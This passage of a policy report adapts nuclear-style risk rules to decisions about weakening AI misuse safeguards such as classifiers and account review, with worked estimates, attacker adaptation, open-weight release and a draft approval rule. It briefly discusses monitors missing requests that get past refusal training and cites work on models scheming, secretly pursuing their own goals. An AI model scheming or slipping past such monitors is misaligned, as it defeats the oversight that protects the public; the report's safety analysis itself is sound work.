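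It is harder to count what every safeguard misses, and the estimates may not be honest. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest having regulators verify the estimates or bringing in more outside assessors. Different assessors could also estimate each step, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no one person controls the result. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes using nuclear-style methods more broadly, but a PRA for AI would lack the decades of failure data that analysts have for pumps and valves.

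*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that monitors are not independent of refusal training. If the finding in its title applies to the developer's classifier, the classifier could score well overall and still miss many of the requests that get past refusal training.

The safeguards don't have to be fully independent, however. If m is the share of those requests that the classifier misses, removing account review adds

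100 × m × 0.5 = 50m successes a year

With a limit of three added successes, m has to be below 6 percent. Suppose the developer tests 600 harmful requests, the model answers 60 of them, and the classifier misses three of those. The observed miss rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 12 percent, and at that rate the change would add about six successes. If the true rate is 5 percent, showing with the same confidence that it is below 6 percent would take about 1,300 requests that the model answers, or 13,000 harmful requests in all. Software can generate that many, but thousands of variations on the same trick provide much less evidence than the same number of independent requests.

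The NRC wants its staff to make sure that a licensee can detect deterioration "long before a significant public health issue results." An AI developer can often detect deterioration in its safeguards this early, for instance when a red-teamer finds a new way around the classifier. It is much less likely to detect the harm, because a person who has obtained instructions from the model can continue without it, and developing a biological weapon may take several years.

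Even if every success were visible, there would be too few to show quickly whether the rate had risen. When the average is 2.5 a year, the chance of five or more in a given year is still 11 percent, so a count of five after the change would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled. This premise fails if the developer plans to wait for signs of harm, but it may hold if the developer watches for failing safeguards.

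For most decisions to relax an AI safeguard, no outside reviewer has the power to refuse. *Certified Safe* (2024) finds approval regulation particularly promising for the most advanced AI. Under it, a developer would need permission to go ahead. Koessler and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which a developer that exceeded a risk limit would have to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the decision.

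The reviewer would need information from developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and from governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers and weak points in society. A formal power to refuse also isn't enough. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, and that serious problems persisted while everyone followed the procedures.

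The case for applying the five principles to AI is therefore strongest when a developer makes a reversible change to one version of a model and can test the remaining safeguards together. It is weakest on the independence of safeguards and on outside review. Better tests would help with independence, but only a government or the developers themselves can create a reviewer with the power to refuse a change.

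### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a pipe failure in a reactor, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard. If people learned that the developer had stopped reviewing accounts, some who had given up would try again. Suppose attempts doubled to 2,000 a year. Even with the better classifier, there would be 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 10 successes a year, and the change would have added 7.5 instead of 2.5. One person could also publish a method that gets past both the model and the classifier, which would raise everyone's chance of success.

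The developer can limit the damage by introducing the change gradually. If it stopped reviewing a tenth of its accounts for three months, the expected increase over that period would be about 0.06 successes, or 0.4 with the worse classifier. That is a good reason to require a trial, but the trial would not show how attackers behave once everybody knows about the change. The developer would also have to keep secret which accounts it had stopped reviewing, so that attackers could not seek them out.

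Because attackers adapt, past success is less reassuring for a safeguard than for a valve. A safeguard that has stopped every known attack for a year may fail the next day because someone has thought of a new one. The developer therefore has to keep testing even if the safeguard and the model have not changed.

### Models that change

A test result applies to the model that the developer tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent by training models to reason about safety rules. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues its own goals. The remaining risk may be acceptable for one model, but a more capable successor could scheme more often or do more harm when it does.

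The developer can respond by letting each approval expire when the model changes significantly and then repeating the comparison. Comparing two versions of the system is easier than estimating total risk, because the same testers can try the same requests on both. If red-teamers do no better after the change than before, the developer may not need to know how many attackers there are.

A relative comparison is less useful when risk does increase. Removing account review doubles the number of successes in both columns of the table, from 2.5 to 5 in one and from 15 to 30 in the other. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring increases in absolute terms for this reason, noting that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. So relative tests can support a change that does no measurable damage to protection, but they can't show that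 an increase in risk is small.

### No agreed measure of harm

Even an accurate count of successful attempts would leave their consequences uncertain. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophe as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. If one successful attempt in 1,000 killed 10,000 people, 2.5 more successes a year would add 25 expected deaths a year. If only one in a million did, they would add 0.025, and nobody has the data to choose between these figures.

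Qualitative tiers could replace some of the missing numbers. The most serious tier might contain changes that affect an AI's help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, and the least serious might contain changes that affect minor fraud. Alaga and colleagues use six tiers, from A to F, to grade whole safety frameworks. They warn that graders may be inconsistent and may struggle to tell neighboring tiers apart.

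Tiers are more useful for deciding who reviews a change than whether it is safe. If a reviewer puts a change in too serious a tier, the developer loses time on an unnecessary review. But if changes to low-tier safeguards get automatic approval, putting a safeguard in too low a tier could expose people to serious harm.

### Releasing the weights

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without the developer's classifier or account review, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. If all 1,000 attempts in the example succeeded without safeguards, publishing the weights would add 997.5 successes a year. The developer could not undo the release because it could not retrieve every copy.

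Supporters of open weights argue that wide access would help society strengthen its defenses enough to offset the danger. Clymer and colleagues leave such arguments outside their safety case. A rule that relies on trials and reversal can't be used to evaluate these arguments. Alaga and colleagues suggest that developers could set separate red lines for releasing a model openly. This seems better than treating open release as an ordinary change to a safeguard.

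Reversible changes can do permanent harm too, since nobody can take back instructions that a user has already copied. Restoring account review after a month would reduce the expected number of added successes to about 0.2, or 1.25 with the worse classifier.

### A draft rule

The following rule is this report's own construction. It covers safeguards against severe misuse on models that the developer runs on its own servers.

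The first part is usable now, because it doesn't require an estimate of total risk. A developer may weaken a safeguard only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It has a written safety case for that version of the model, and it identifies every claim that the change affects. If a law or contract requires the safeguard, it gets an exemption first.
2. It keeps at least one safeguard that prevents dangerous help and one that detects people who are getting such help anyway. It tests each remaining safeguard on attacks that get past the others.
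3. Red-teamers with more skill and time than the expected attackers do not find the system materially easier to misuse after the change. The developer may add another safeguard to achieve this.
4. It can restore the old safeguard within a day. It starts with a small share of users and states beforehand which test results will make it reverse the change.
5. A reviewer who does not benefit from the change can refuse it. For misuse that could kill thousands of people, the reviewer must be outside the company.
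6. The approval expires when the model, its remaining safeguards or its permitted uses change significantly.

The second part needs better measurement, as well as a public decision about acceptable risk:

7. A change may add a small number of successful misuse attempts if the increase and the total are both below limits that a regulator has set.
8. The developer adds up the effects of all earlier changes and counts them against the same limits.
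9. The developer may approve small changes itself once outside checks have shown that its past estimates were accurate.

Under the first part, a reviewer should not let the developer in the example drop account review, even if the classifier misses only 5 percent of what gets past the model's refusals. The proposal fails the second condition because no remaining safeguard would detect misuse after the model has answered. It probably fails the third as well, since attackers would no longer lose time to bans.

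The developer could propose to have software screen the accounts and send only the most suspicious fifth to its staff. To test this, red-teamers could open 200 accounts and behave like attackers. If full review caught 100 of them and the screening system caught 98, the reviewer might reasonably approve a trial. If the screening system caught only 70, the developer would have to improve it or add another safeguard.

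"Materially easier" is a matter of judgment, like the NRC's "significant", and two reviewers could disagree about a system that caught 90. The first part would also block some changes that add very little risk, because developers can't yet prove that an increase is small. Blocking those changes would be expensive for developers and inconvenient for legitimate users, so developers have a good reason to collect the measurements that the second part needs.
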